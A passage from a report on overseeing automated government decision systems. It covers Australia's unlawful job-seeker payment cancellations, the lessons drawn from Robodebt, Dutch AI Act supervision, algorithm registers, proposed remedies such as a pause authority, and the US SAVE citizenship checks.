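Even the head of the department could not reliably stop the software. DEWR's secretary also paused cancellations under section 42AM on 24 September 2024, but the system cancelled another 45 people's payments under that section between October and December.

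The Ombudsman made seven recommendations. It said DEWR should not resume the cancellations until its processes complied with the law, and that both agencies should train their staff in how to use discretion, check the system continuously and plan how to repair large errors. It also said they should give everyone who works on new legislation a short guide, called a "placemat", to who is responsible for what, including the software. DEWR accepted all seven and admitted that its controls were fragmented across its legal, policy and operational teams. Services Australia accepted the five that concerned it and promised a protocol with DEWR on drafting laws.

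### Did the missing decision matter?

DEWR's own review suggests that the error changed the outcome for most of the people affected. The review set out to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, or about two-thirds. This is evidence against DEWR's earlier belief that the amendment merely described existing practice. If that belief were right, a proper decision would usually have ended in cancellation anyway.

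The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), published that month, reports that 604 people had received a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445 each. DEWR had asked another 361 people for more information because its files did not show that they had lost out. Of the 54 who replied, 37 qualified for payment, which suggests that many of the 307 who did not reply would have qualified too.

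The Ombudsman found this approach unfair. DEWR's first letter did not say when the cancellation had happened, and anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of it had to make a separate claim. No one had done so by December. Robodebt had also required people with little money to find old records to correct a government mistake.

### Providers' decisions

The second report also looked at how people had reached the Penalty Zone. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had recorded against people there, and rejected 27% of them. Common reasons were illness and confusion about the requirement. The system had already suspended these people's payments, because it suspends payments immediately for people in the Penalty Zone, while other job seekers get five working days to respond.

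Services Australia also assessed 3,820 people between July and September 2024 to see whether they could do what their providers had asked. It concluded that 51% could not, in most cases because of something they had not disclosed before. Services Australia objected to calling this overturning providers' decisions, because its officers assess the person's situation afresh. Either way, a provider had set tasks the person could not manage and recorded several failures before anyone found out.

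These figures were valuable feedback about providers, but DEWR could not show the Ombudsman how it used them. Its public performance ratings were little help, because DEWR rated a provider "moderate", meaning it met expectations, when it had too little data about that provider. In the year to June 2024, providers issued almost 1.4 million suspensions to about 734,000 people. Over two years DEWR recorded four significant breaches, all by one provider, and issued 11 warning notices, although it also recovered A$7 million.

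The Ombudsman made eight recommendations, including clearer reasons for penalties, better records from providers and regular use of the data on rejected decisions. It also recommended reviewing the immediate suspensions and ideally giving people in the Penalty Zone five days as well. Services Australia declined that recommendation because suspensions were a policy matter for DEWR. It described the division of tasks correctly, but that division left the agency with the best evidence of wrongful suspensions without the power to end them.

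### From the law to the code

In December 2024 DEWR hired the consultancy Deloitte to find out whether the system did what the law required. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concluded that nobody could confirm that it did. The main reason was a lack of *traceability*, the ability to follow a decision from the act through the policy to the code and back.

DEWR gave the reviewers documents that listed more than 370 business rules. Many of the rules had no consistent link to a section of the law or a policy. The documents also mixed rules about people, such as when a person's failure counts, with rules that only kept the software running. Programmers had made hurried fixes and written some policy settings directly into the code. Staff had to reverse-engineer the system to explain how it had handled one person's case. A tribunal reviewing a case might never learn the legal basis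 for what the software had done.

Deloitte recommended a register that links each rule to its legal source. If DEWR had kept one in 2021, the entry for section 42AF would have listed the rule that cancelled payments automatically, and the lawyers who changed "must" to "may" could have seen the conflict much more easily. The register might still not have been enough, because Services Australia asked about that exact word and then accepted DEWR's assurance.

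The review also covered three coding errors that had affected 1,326 people, mostly by keeping them in the Penalty Zone too long. Programmers had introduced one of them while repairing other errors. Deloitte says two went undetected for more than five years, but the Ombudsman's timeline shows that DEWR's IT staff had found one by April 2020, less than two years after the launch. DEWR's programme staff discovered the wrongful penalties only in July 2023, and the repair followed within weeks.

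Deloitte calculated a detected error rate below 0.01% and argued that this did not justify suspending the whole framework. But the rate includes only errors that DEWR had found, in a system that Deloitte itself said could hide them. It was also calculated across every case the system handled, most of which never came close to a penalty. Among cancellations under section 42AF after the law changed, the error rate was 100%.

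Deloitte had to reissue the review on 26 September 2025 to correct false references and a faulty summary of *Amato*, the court case that helped end Robodebt. Critics linked some of the false references to Deloitte's use of generative AI. Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings. The Ombudsman reached similar conclusions about the section 42AF cancellations from the agencies' own answers and emails, so those conclusions do not depend on Deloitte's references.

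### Which lessons did the government adopt?

The Royal Commission made 56 numbered recommendations and an unnumbered one about Cabinet secrecy. The *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all 56, at least in principle. The recommendations came too late to prevent the error in the Targeted Compliance Framework, because the amended law took effect 15 months before the commission reported. But they came two months before DEWR's outside lawyers noticed the error, so they could have ended it sooner.

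| Lesson from Robodebt | Why it did not stop the later cancellations |
|---|---|
| Tell ministers whether a new scheme needs a change in the law | Parliament had changed the law, and the software needed to follow |
| Share legal advice between the agencies involved | The recommendation covered DSS and Services Australia, but DEWR owned this framework |
| Finalise draft legal advice within three months, or record why not | This too was addressed to DSS and Services Australia, and DEWR's draft took about six months |
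| Create a consistent legal framework for automated decisions | DEWR postponed its own safeguards to wait for it |
| Help the Ombudsman's investigations | DEWR reported the problem itself, but more than a year after learning of it |

In Robodebt, officials introduced a new practice without changing the law. In the later case, they kept an old practice after Parliament had changed the law. A check on new proposals catches the first kind of error, but to catch the second, someone has to review existing software whenever the law changes.

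Several recommendations also addressed only the links between agencies that had failed. For example, the commission told the government to take legal advice on data exchanges between Services Australia and the tax office. Services Australia worked just as closely with DEWR, but it was only after the Ombudsman's 2025 report that the two agreed to write down who checks how new laws affect software.

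The government's plan for a law on automated decisions delayed another safeguard. The 2022 act required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on fairness, human rights, privacy and transparency for people who use online employment services. DEWR had a draft when the Royal Commission reported, but then put it aside so that the rules would match the planned law. More than three years after Parliament required the rules, DEWR still had not issued them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman pointed out that DEWR could have issued the rules and revised them later.

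Some things improved after Robodebt. In that scheme, officials misled the Ombudsman about legal advice, and the scheme continued for more than two years. In the later case, DEWR eventually acted on its advice, informed the Ombudsman, commissioned an outside review and began paying compensation. It also paused three more kinds of penalty while it checked whether they were lawful. The cancellations under section 42AF were still on hold in December 2025.

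## Can outside overseers see what the agencies cannot?

In both Britain and Australia, outsiders eventually found faults that the agencies had missed. British auditors compared the pilot of the child benefit match with its rollout, and the Australian Ombudsman read two agencies' correspondence about one word in a bill. By then, thousands of families and hundreds of job seekers had lost payments. How early an overseer can find such a fault depends largely on what prompts it to look and whose records it can demand.

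### What each overseer can do

Overseers' powers vary between countries, but the usual pattern looks like this:

| Overseer | What starts an inquiry | What it may demand | Can it follow a case across agencies? | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | A complaint, a reported data leak or its own decision | Information about any use of personal data | Yes, as far as the data travel | Changes to unlawful data use or an end to it, and often a fine |
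| Audit office | Its own work programme | Accounts, files and explanations | Yes, among the bodies it audits | Usually nothing |
| Ombudsman | A complaint or its own decision | Documents and answers | Yes, among the bodies in its mandate | Usually nothing |
| Court or tribunal | A case that somebody brings | Evidence that bears on the case | Rarely beyond the decision in dispute | Annulment of the decision, sometimes compensation |
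| Sector inspectorate | An inspection plan, an incident or a tip | Records and access within its sector | Only within its sector | Anything from advice to binding orders |

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, notes that ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Parliament has to press the minister, who then presses the head of the agency. If the agencies answer to different ministers, Parliament has to press each one. Bovens adds that ombudsmen can still be very effective at securing redress without formal sanctions.

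In the imaginary housing case, a tribunal hearing one tenant's appeal would have no reason to ask the data service for its old trial result. An inspectorate for municipal services might find that the payslip check had stopped, but the data service would probably be outside the inspectorate's sector.

The data protection authority comes closest to being able both to see across agencies and to intervene. It can follow a wage record from the tax agency to the municipality, and it can stop the match if it breaks data protection law. But it needs a reason to investigate, and the people affected may not give it one. A tenant who gets a letter about undeclared earnings will probably dispute the decision and may never suspect that the data exchange behind it was at fault.

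Overseers also work at different levels of government. Dutch city councils appoint municipal ombudsmen, and the municipality must cooperate with their investigations, as de Troya and colleagues explain. That mandate does not cover a national agency, even if the agency's outdated record caused the problem.

Private suppliers can hide more than agencies can. Bunnell reports that courts in the United States have persistently protected software that private companies build for public agencies as a trade secret, and that open-records laws often exempt trade secrets. Agencies also tend to reply slowly or incompletely to requests for source code. A claimant's lawyer may therefore prove that a decision was wrong without learning whether the same code is making the same mistake in other people's cases.

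### Many eyes

A public body rarely answers to only one overseer. Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds of forum that can call it to account:

- political forums, such as elected representatives, voters and the media
- courts
- administrative forums, such as auditors, ombudsmen and inspectors
- professional bodies
- interest groups, charities and clients

These forums ask for different information and apply different standards, so they can reach different verdicts on the same conduct. Bovens calls this the problem of *many eyes*.

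In the housing case, a councillor who sees that savings have risen and overpayments have fallen since the payslip check ended may well congratulate the benefits manager, while the tribunal keeps ruling against the municipality. An auditor might ask whether the savings are real, and a tenants' union might ask how many people fell behind on their rent.

Each verdict can be right by its own standard, but a manager who can't satisfy everyone will probably attend first to whoever sets the budget. Bovens points out that officials adjust their policies in anticipation of a forum's verdict. A powerful forum with a narrow standard could therefore shape daily work more than several weaker ones that ask better questions.

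Different standards also have an advantage, because an auditor who looks for waste and a judge who looks for unlawful decisions are less likely to miss the same fault than two auditors with the same checklist.

### Does overlap make oversight more reliable?

The American political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap in his 1969 paper "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". He compared duplication, which administrative reformers usually treat as waste, to spare parts that keep a machine running when one part fails. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), Landau draws on the mathematician John von Neumann to argue that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" yield "geometric increases in reliability". Each added spare part reduces the chance of total failure by the same factor, so a few may be enough.

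Suppose three overseers examine the same system and each misses a given fault 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

Overseers are independent if one missing a fault makes the others no more likely to miss it. Anything that hides the fault from all of them breaks that independence. Suppose there are three overseers, and in 40% of cases the information that would reveal a fault reaches none of them, perhaps because nobody recorded it. In the other 60%, each independently has a 30% chance of missing the fault. The probability that all three miss it is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3³, or about 41.6%.

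| Number of overseers | All miss the fault if their misses are independent | All miss it if the information reaches nobody in 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 58% |
| 2 | 9% | 45.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 41.6% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 40.5% |

The last column can never fall below 40%, however many overseers the government adds. Engineers know this limit well. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA technical paper, explains that no amount of redundancy can reduce a machine's total risk of failure below the risk from a shared cause. Cutting the 40% to 20% would bring the figure for three overseers down to about 22%. In this example, a government would gain far more by getting the information disclosed than by appointing a fourth overseer.

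Individual track records can hide the dependence between overseers. Each overseer in the second case misses 58% of faults. An official who knew only that figure and assumed the overseers were independent would expect all three to miss the same fault 19.5% of the time, less than half the true rate.

The numbers are invented, but overseers can miss the same problem for the same reason. They may all rely on the same official report, or an agency may mislead them all. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, warns in a passage quoted by Farnam Street that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact". Sagan adds that extra components can create a fault that disables all the others. Among overseers, this might happen if the audit office drops a planned inquiry because it hears that the data protection authority is investigating, but the authority looks only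 at data security.

Overlapping oversight burdens agencies even when it works. If three overseers each wrongly object to 10% of sound systems, and their mistakes are independent, about 27% of sound systems will face at least one mistaken objection. Officials will have to answer these objections, possibly with staff who would otherwise check payslips.

Bunnell proposes that American cities and states each set up a single independent commission for public algorithms, with power to make rules, hear cases and enforce its decisions. By Landau's reasoning, this is risky because no other body would catch the faults the commission missed. But if the commission could obtain information that other overseers never see, and then missed only 10% of faults, it would do better than the three overseers in the example together, each of which misses half. The choice between one overseer and several therefore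 depends heavily on what information each can demand.

### The Dutch coordinating supervisor

In a third approach, the Netherlands kept its many supervisors and asked one of them to coordinate the rest. After the childcare benefits scandal, the government gave this task to the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), which carried it out through a Department for the Coordination of Algorithmic Oversight. Segeren and colleagues describe the department's job as analysing risks that cut across sectors and working with each sector's supervisors. The department was to pay special attention to transparency, arbitrary decisions and discrimination.

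When Segeren studied the department in 2024, it had no formal powers and relied on informal methods. It could point out that a benefit agency's software needed inspecting, but another supervisor had to use its own powers to inspect it. Segeren also found that the organisations involved were already cooperating about as much as they could. More meetings were therefore unlikely to make up for the missing powers.

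The AP as a whole could already intervene under the GDPR if an algorithm used personal data in an unlawful, unfair or opaque way, or if an agency planned such a use. But it could not make other supervisors join an inquiry into a chain of agencies.

### Who will supervise the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to appoint supervisors, which offered a chance to give the Dutch data protection authority (AP) more authority. In November 2024 the AP and the Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure (RDI) sent ministers their third set of recommendations (*3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening*) on how to divide supervision.

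The cabinet largely followed the supervisors' advice. It announced its plan to parliament in April 2026, in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026). Ten bodies would share the work:

| Area | Planned supervisor |
|---|---|
| Public benefits, education, employment, policing, migration and most other high-risk uses | AP |
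| Critical infrastructure | RDI or the transport inspectorate |
| Financial services | The financial markets authority and the central bank |
| Products such as machines, toys and medical devices | The product safety authority, RDI and the labour, transport and health inspectorates |
| Courts | The procurator general at the Supreme Court and the head of the Council of State's judicial division |

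The RDI would be the central contact point and would coordinate the other supervisors together with the AP. The cabinet wanted organisations to deal with supervisors they already knew. Where no obvious supervisor existed, it chose the AP to avoid splitting the work further.

Members of five parties questioned the plan in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026). Several asked how the cabinet would stop ten supervisors from interpreting the same law differently. The right-wing party JA21 asked how the AP and the RDI could enforce coordination, and which supervisor would lead when their powers overlapped. The liberal VVD complained that the cabinet had described but not justified its decision to spread the work.

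Under the plan, the AP would supervise AI that assesses eligibility for public benefits, whether a municipality or a national agency used it, so a chain of benefit agencies would have one AI Act supervisor. The harder division is within the AP itself. The cabinet wants the AP to keep its AI Act work independent of its GDPR work, with a board member who must consent to every AI Act decision. If a simple data match feeds a learned risk score, the GDPR staff would handle the match, but both they and the AI Act staff would have an interest in the score. Like the agencies, the two groups would need to share their findings.

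Agencies may also misclassify a system. In March 2026 the AP reported that organisations often mislabel AI systems as algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). An agency that does this might overlook its duties under the AI Act, and the AP's AI staff might never hear of the system.

The new supervisors cannot use the AI Act's powers to enforce its obligations until a Dutch implementing law takes effect, although the obligations apply directly in the meantime. The draft law went out for public consultation with the April letter, after which it still had to go to the Council of State for advice and through both chambers of parliament. The cabinet accepted that this would probably take longer than the Act allows.

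Monterie (2026) reported in *AP waarschuwt* that the AP was still only the intended supervisor in August 2026. From December 2027, public bodies will have to send the AP a report on each fundamental rights assessment that the Act requires. The AP has invited organisations to practise in a pilot and offered them feedback. The reports should give the AP a regular supply of mandatory information, which its coordinating department lacked in 2024. They will be less useful if each agency assesses only its own step.

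Money is another constraint. The AP will have €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026, according to *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026). In April the cabinet was still working out what the new tasks would cost, and it left open whether supervisors would get extra money or have to drop other work.

### What an algorithm register reveals

Overseers can't ask about a system they have never heard of. An *algorithm register*, a public list of the algorithms a government uses, should help with that. The Dutch government says its national register is for citizens, their advocates, the media and supervisors.

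De Troya and colleagues tested how much informed readers can learn from a register. They used one entry from a Dutch city's register, on Avola, the rule-based tool that caseworkers use to assess welfare claims. The eight participants were four municipal employees, two members of the municipal ombudsman's staff, and one person each from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation, which campaigns for open government.

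Six of the participants corrected the researchers' draft map in three-hour workshops, with municipal staff in one group and outsiders in another. Each person worked alone for 40 minutes, guided by a sheet of 11 questions, then spent another 40 minutes comparing notes.

The register listed 18 algorithms in use and two that the city had retired. Avola's entry included the data the tool used, the articles of law it applied, how to complain, and a statement that a caseworker made the final decision. It also recorded that the city had assessed Avola's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but it gave only the word "Yes" beside each assessment and no results.

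The outsiders asked who had carried out the assessments, when, and whether the assessments covered the current version of the software. They also asked what was in the incident reports the city sent to the developer. One observed that the register stressed the caseworker's final say but couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. A caseworker who is short of time and must justify any disagreement with Avola to quality-assurance staff may find it easier to agree.

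The municipal staff explained that the aldermen, who run the city, had commissioned both Avola and the register, and relied on the risk assessments to decide whether to approve a system. A weak assessment could therefore mislead the aldermen as well as the public.

The city's fundamental rights assessment was weak on the most important point because it did not quantify Avola's errors. One municipal employee's account suggested that the staff lacked the expertise or time to do better. The developer may have tested Avola more thoroughly than the assessment shows.

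In one loss scenario from the study's STPA, a claimant complains to the ombudsman, who asks how the software implements the law. The city provides the assessment, which mentions "legal tests" without describing them, so the ombudsman still can't judge. In another, a campaign group considering going to court files a freedom of information request for evidence of errors. It receives the same assessment, which gives no error rate.

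Both scenarios are hypothetical, but the number really is missing, and its absence shows how a single gap can limit several overseers at once. The ombudsman, the campaigners and a judge cannot consult a figure that nobody calculated. An auditor with access to the files could sample decided claims and count the errors, which none of the others is well placed to do.

### Doubts about maps and registers

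The ombudsman's staff had found the systems view foreign to their work, and they also doubted the register. One of them thought it gave only "the illusion of explanatory power". They may be right about a single complaint, because the claimant's file and a conversation with her caseworker will usually explain more than a map. A map becomes useful when the ombudsman wants to know who else has the same problem and which agency could fix it.

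These are the views of two people, one of whom had been in the job for less than a year. The study also covered a single tool in a city willing to open its files, and no caseworkers, claimants or developers took part. It is good evidence of what one register entry left out, but it can't establish how well registers work in general.

The Rotterdam Court of Auditors examined the city's algorithm register in 2024 and concluded that it was unclear whom the register was meant to inform. De Troya and colleagues cite the auditors and a 2025 paper by Nieuwenhuizen for the finding that registers contain too little information or are too technical for citizens. The auditors and Nieuwenhuizen have both suggested writing registers for supervisors and watchdog groups instead. That seems sensible, since an auditor can use a technical description that most claimants couldn't understand. But publication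 alone doesn't oblige anyone to ask questions or answer them, which is why Bovens does not count transparency as accountability.

According to Nieuwenhuizen, a register can also have a "disciplinary effect" on the agencies themselves and serve as a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". To complete an entry, staff have to find out which algorithms they use, what could go wrong and which safeguards exist. This could help even if no citizen reads the entry.

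Avola is mixed evidence for that view. The city listed the tool and carried out both assessments, but it gave no usable answer to the question about errors, and the register still let it record a plain "Yes". A better test would be to ask agencies what they changed while preparing their entries.

Registers are also harder to keep accurate when a chain of agencies is involved, because each agency usually describes only its own software. In the housing case, the data service would register the match and might truthfully list the municipality's payslip check as a safeguard. The municipality runs no matching software, so it might register nothing. When the municipality dropped the check, nobody would have a reason to correct the data service's entry.

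## What would let someone see the whole system, and at what cost?

An overseer who distrusted the register entry for the hypothetical housing match could ask for every tenant's wages, rent and address. Those records would not show that the municipality had stopped asking for payslips, because tenants' files don't describe its procedures.

### Seeing people and seeing the system

A government that combines everyone's records gains *data visibility*, the ability to look up what it knows about a person. It can still lack *system visibility*, the ability to tell how its agencies, rules and software behave together, including how often they make mistakes, how long the mistakes last and what has recently changed.

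In the housing case, a single sheet of totals would let someone see most of what they can't now see about the whole system. The figures below follow from the earlier worked example. The last row assumes that someone carefully reviews a random sample of 200 suspensions.

| Figure | With the payslip check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flags sent | 6,700 | 6,700 |
| Flags an officer checked | 6,700 | 0 |
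| Flags the payslips disproved | 3,520 | 0 |
| Payments suspended | 3,180 | 6,700 |
| Suspensions reversed on appeal | 147 | 490 |
| Eligible tenants among 200 sampled suspensions | about 92 | about 146 |

The sheet contains no names. The second row shows the change in procedure, and the last shows how it affected tenants. At the average price DWP pays councils for a housing-benefit review, the sample would cost about £6,000. Its estimate would usually be within seven percentage points of the true share.

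Some questions do need individual records. To find every tenant who suffered from the same wage error, someone has to compare the data service's flags with the municipality's suspensions. HMRC could have spotted its Northern Irish problem only by knowing where claimants lived. But such comparisons can be small and temporary. To estimate what had happened to everyone in its Dutch study, PwC reconstructed only one file in twenty. (Totals can give people away too. If a village has one suspended tenant, the neighbours may work out who it is, so agencies should withhold very small counts.)

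### Six remedies

Six changes would make a shared system easier to see or easier to stop. Each answers a failure in one of the documented cases.

| Remedy | Who could hold it | A failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| One named owner | A senior official at the policy owner | Nobody was in charge of HMRC's child benefit match |
| A duty to announce changes | Every agency in the chain | HMRC moved its payroll check without telling the review board |
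| A shared control-structure map | The owner, with corrections from every agency | Australian lawyers drafted a law without knowing what the software did |
| Reversed decisions reported back | The deciding agency sends them, the data supplier uses them | Dutch tax staff could treat an unproven tip as grounds for a new one |
| Corrections that travel downstream | The supplier sends them, every recipient acts on them | Copies of the Dutch fraud database outlived the original |
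| Authority to pause | The owner, and somebody outside the chain | Australian cancellations ran for ten months after the first legal warning |

### A named owner

The owner is one official who answers for the whole chain, receives the sheet of totals and has to explain it. Thomas and colleagues made an owner their main recommendation for the American hospital alerts. Nouws proposed a "system-level designer", a similar position inside a public organisation, and tried out the wider set of design principles in a simulation. Neither Nouws nor Thomas and colleagues measured whether an owner reduces harm in a working system.

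An owner at the housing ministry can't give orders to the tax agency, and a minister who seeks control of another minister's department will meet resistance. But the owner may not need general authority over the other agencies. Three narrower powers would cover most of the housing case: to demand figures from every agency, to stop the municipality from acting on flags, and to take a dispute to someone senior to both ministers, who must answer in writing by a fixed date. Without these powers, the owner would be blamed for failures but have little ability to prevent them.

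Appointing an owner could also make the other agencies less careful, since each would know that someone else is responsible. Officials change jobs, so the duty should belong to a post, and each holder should give the next a written handover.

### A duty to announce changes

Under this duty, an agency tells its partners before it changes anything they rely on. The data-sharing agreement can list what counts: removing or moving a check, or changing who gets flagged, what a field means, or the law behind a decision. If HMRC had been under this duty in May 2025, the review board would have heard about the payroll check two months before its final approval.

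But an agency can't announce a change it hasn't noticed, such as the Home Office's longer search period. A test would have been more useful here than a duty to announce changes. HMRC could have checked the travel dates in the first hundred matches.

The Australian case shows that telling a partner isn't enough either. Services Australia saw the draft bill, asked about the crucial word and settled for DEWR's assurance. So the notice should come with a question the recipient must answer for itself, such as "which of your decisions will now be unlawful?"

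A broad duty to report changes would produce more notices than people would read. The American hospitals, for example, had about 4,000 alert rules. Limiting the duty to changes in safeguards, selection and definitions keeps the number manageable, but someone could wrongly class a change as minor. For example, the staff who moved HMRC's payroll check thought they were only streamlining the process.

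### A shared map

A control-structure map takes little work to draft, and each agency can correct the part it knows. In Australia, an arrow labelled "software cancels the payment at once" might have been enough to make the lawyers ask about it. Nouws suggests a related document, a "socio-technical specification", which describes the people and rules around the software as well as the code.

The evidence comes from de Troya and colleagues' workshops, where people who corrected such maps found hazards. No study has compared agencies that keep a map with agencies that don't.

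Maps go out of date, and an old one may be worse than none because people trust it. One fix is to bar the agencies from renewing their data-sharing agreement until each has signed a current map. Officials may also map how the system is supposed to work rather than how it does. Nouws and Dobbe point out that an AI system may depend on datasets held in other parts of an organisation, which a team mapping its own work could easily leave out. Somebody should check the map by following a few real cases from start to finish.

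### Reversed decisions reported back

Each flag gets a number. When the municipality settles a case, it returns the number with a code: confirmed, disproved, undecided or reversed on appeal. The data service can then see which kinds of flag turn out to be wrong and change how it matches data.

The reports can be misleading. In the housing example, payslips disprove 53% of flags while the municipality checks them. After it stops checking, the data service learns only of the 490 successful appeals, or 7% of flags. Its apparent error rate would fall from 53% to 7% in the same year that wrongful suspensions more than tripled. The reports therefore have to include how many flags were checked, and someone has to check a random sample of the rest. UWV already does something close to this with randomly chosen investigations, which also help it find people the risk scan misses.

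Somebody must also want the information. Services Australia's rejections of providers' reports were useful feedback, but DEWR could not show that it used them. An agency paid for each case it flags has little reason to find out that its flags are wrong. Publishing the error rate would help, because an auditor or a journalist might then ask about it.

### Corrections that travel downstream

When an employer corrects a bonus that it reported twice, the tax agency fixes its own record. In a better arrangement, it would also send the correction to everyone who had received the wrong figure. The municipality would then lift the suspension, and its debt team would stop collecting.

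Article 19 of the EU's GDPR already requires a data controller that corrects personal data to tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The US Privacy Act imposes a similar duty for disclosures that an agency has logged. But neither provision requires the recipient to reopen every decision that used the uncorrected data.

Automatic corrections carry their own risk, because a mistaken correction spreads as quickly as a true one. A sensible rule would let the software restore a tenant's payment the same day if the new figure helps her, but require an officer to ask her about the figure first if it hurts her. This would let a few overpayments through.

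The remedy also depends on knowing who holds copies, and the Dutch tax administration did not know. A log of every disclosure would help, but the log would itself be sensitive because it would record who has claimed what and who has come under suspicion.

### Authority to pause

When overseers have no power to pause a harmful system, stopping it tends to take a campaign. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 algorithms that critics wanted gone, run by companies as well as governments. The owners had abandoned 24 of them, mostly after putting them into use. In Arkansas, a new algorithm cut home care hours for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Nobody in the state could explain one person's cut. The state dropped the algorithm three years later, after a court invalidated it.

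The researchers picked well-documented cases, so the 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate. Their account of the sequence is more useful, with people discovering a harm, gathering evidence, publicising it and arguing with the system's owner before anyone decides what to do. A manager with authority to pause the system could act as soon as the evidence arrived.

Deciding what to pause matters as much as deciding who may pause it. If SVB halted its child benefit software altogether, families would have to wait for their money. The municipality in the housing case could instead stop only new suspensions and keep paying rent. It would pay some ineligible tenants for another month, but it could try to recover that money, whereas an eviction is hard to reverse.

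The pause also has to work. DEWR's software kept cancelling some payments after the department's secretary had paused them. Agencies could rehearse a pause as they do a fire drill. Managers who have promised savings will hesitate to order one, so the owner should set a trigger in advance, such as a sample in which more than a fifth of the suspended tenants are found to be eligible. Someone outside the chain should also have the power to order a pause.

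If a government could afford only one of the six remedies, reported outcomes with a random sample would be the best value. Without them, an owner has little evidence to act on, and nothing triggers a pause. They also reveal harm that nobody thought to include on the map. However, they only help if the government acts on them, and one that has ignored warnings before can ignore these results too.

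### The order against information silos

The United States has put far more effort into data visibility. *Executive Order 14243*, which President Trump signed on 20 March 2025, directed the heads of federal agencies to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and systems to find waste, fraud and abuse. The order covers combining records as well as sharing them. Agency heads had 30 days to rescind or change guidance that stood in the way. They also had to secure "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data held by third parties.

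The order applies only as far as the law allows, and its stated aims of reducing duplication and improving the detection of overpayments are respectable. But it deals only with making data visible, and contains nothing about checking whether combined records are accurate, measuring how many flags are wrong, or telling other agencies about corrections.

### SAVE

Congress created SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of people who applied for benefits. The Department of Homeland Security runs SAVE and enlarged it in response to the order about elections that the president signed on 25 March 2025, rather than the order on silos.

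The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes three changes to SAVE. The system now covers people who have been citizens since birth. It also searches the records of the Social Security Administration, which runs government pensions and issues the number most Americans use as an identifier. Officials can now upload a list of people instead of looking them up one by one.

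A state election office now works through these steps:

1. It uploads voters' names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers.
2. SAVE sends the list to Social Security, which returns what its files show, including a citizenship code.
3. If the code suggests a non-citizen and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches further federal records and staff review the responses.
4. If no immigration number is available, the search ends and SAVE asks for more information.
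5. Unless SAVE has identified the voter as a citizen, the standard agreement tells the state to ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

The weak point is the citizenship code. An immigrant may get a Social Security number years before becoming a citizen, and has no duty to report the change until asking for a new card or claiming a benefit. The file can therefore still list a citizen as a foreigner. This rarely matters for paying pensions, so Social Security had little reason to seek updates. Homeland Security warned in internal documents from July and September 2025 that "shortfalls in data accuracy" could produce false results.

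The government pooled records on most of the population, but SAVE still couldn't connect a voter's old Social Security entry with the newer record of her naturalisation if she had no immigration number on file. This is odd because Homeland Security's own immigration service naturalises most new citizens.

### How often SAVE was wrong

The government told the Supreme Court that the new SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential non-citizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). That is about one voter in 2,300. In December, News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reported on an examination that found 22% of the people flagged were citizens.

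If that share held for all 28,635, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 6,300 citizens. That would be an error for one voter in 10,000, but also more than a fifth of its flags. As with the housing match, a supporter could accurately cite the first figure and a critic the second. The remaining 78% may also include people whose status nobody settled.

The rate compares well with HMRC's travel match, where most of the families who lost payments were eligible. But a missed vote can't be restored later, as HMRC's payments can. Four naturalised citizens described in sworn statements how Texas had used SAVE to question their registration. Texas gave people 30 days to prove their citizenship. Two of the four did so, and the other two were still off the roll when they made their statements. Texas had also announced that it would refer supposed non-citizens to the state attorney general if they had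 voted.

The total effect on the electorate seems to have been small. Five weeks before the November elections, News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported that the search for non-citizens had not produced large purges.

### Who answers for a SAVE response?

The Department of Homeland Security denied that its system had caused the voters' trouble. Its *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026) attributed harms to the "independent decisions of state officials". Its *Reply in support of emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay* (2026) added that a search by Social Security number shows the state only that someone is a citizen, is dead or needs further checking.

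This defence has some merit, because Texas chose the deadline and cancelled the registrations. But Homeland Security wrote the standard agreement that tells states to demand proof, and it had urged them to upload their entire voter rolls. Data suppliers usually make this defence, and SCHUFA's was similar. A named owner for the whole chain could not use it.

### The lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, a civic group, and its co-plaintiffs won in June 2026, when Judge Sparkle Sooknanan set the changes aside. She held that the enlarged system violated the Social Security Act, which restricts disclosure of Social Security numbers, and the Privacy Act, which generally forbids agencies to use records for purposes incompatible with the one they were collected for. She also held that the agencies had acted arbitrarily.

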